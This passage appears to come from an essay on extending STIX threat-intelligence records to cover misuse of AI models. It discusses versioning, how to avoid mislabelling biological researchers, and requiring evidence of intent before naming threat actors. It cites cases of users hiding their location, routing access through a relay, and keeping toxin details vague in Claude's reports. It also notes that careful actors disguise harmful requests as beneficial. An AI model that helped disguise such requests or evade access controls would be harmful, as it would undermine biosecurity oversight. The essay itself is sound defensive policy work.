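The other fields should last longer because their definitions don't depend on particular products or methods. "Orchestration", for instance, is defined by who chooses the steps, so it could apply to agents that don't exist yet. But too many cases might eventually get the same value. If most intrusions involve orchestration by 2028, the field will no longer separate unusual cases from ordinary ones, and its maintainers may need to split that value into narrower ones.

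OASIS encourages extension creators to use version numbers that distinguish small corrections from changes that break compatibility. Maintainers could add new activities in minor versions and save changes of meaning for major ones. They should never give an old value a new meaning, which MITRE did with the number TA0005. If they split a value, they should keep the old one as a broader category so that analysts can still compare totals from different years.

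### Could researchers end up on a list of threats?

A wrong label could harm innocent people most in biological research. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some could have helped people make dangerous pathogens or toxins. Listing every user from these institutions as a threat actor would mostly mislabel scientists.

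Hiding a location is not enough to show harmful intent, because a researcher may do it only to use Claude in a country where it is unavailable. Even secrecy about the work can be ambiguous. One researcher in Anthropic's report had Claude keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports, perhaps to hide dangerous work or to protect unpublished results.

The scheme should therefore require positive evidence of harmful intent before a developer creates a threat actor or intrusion set object. In the relay case, this rule would exclude the customer who drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application. It might also exclude the relay's operator, who broke Anthropic's rules on access but may not have known or cared what the customers were doing. The developer could instead record the case in a STIX "grouping", which can hold material from an unfinished investigation,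 without labeling anyone a threat.

A strict rule about intent may keep the people who most need investigation out of threat records. Anthropic argues that obvious malice often indicates an unsophisticated actor, since careful ones make their requests look beneficial. A neutral record, with a fixed date for review or deletion, would let a developer keep connecting evidence about these careful actors.

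Even if a scientist's record in a shared threat database were worded neutrally, recipients might reasonably assume that the scientist was under suspicion, as they might for everyone else in it. STIX can attach sharing restrictions to individual fields, so a developer could share the type of research and the means of access while withholding the person's name and institution. Anthropic took a similar approach in its public report and also withheld the countries and the specific biological agents. In most dual-use cases, the developer should probably keep even the neutral record to itself unless another company or a public authority has a specific need for it.
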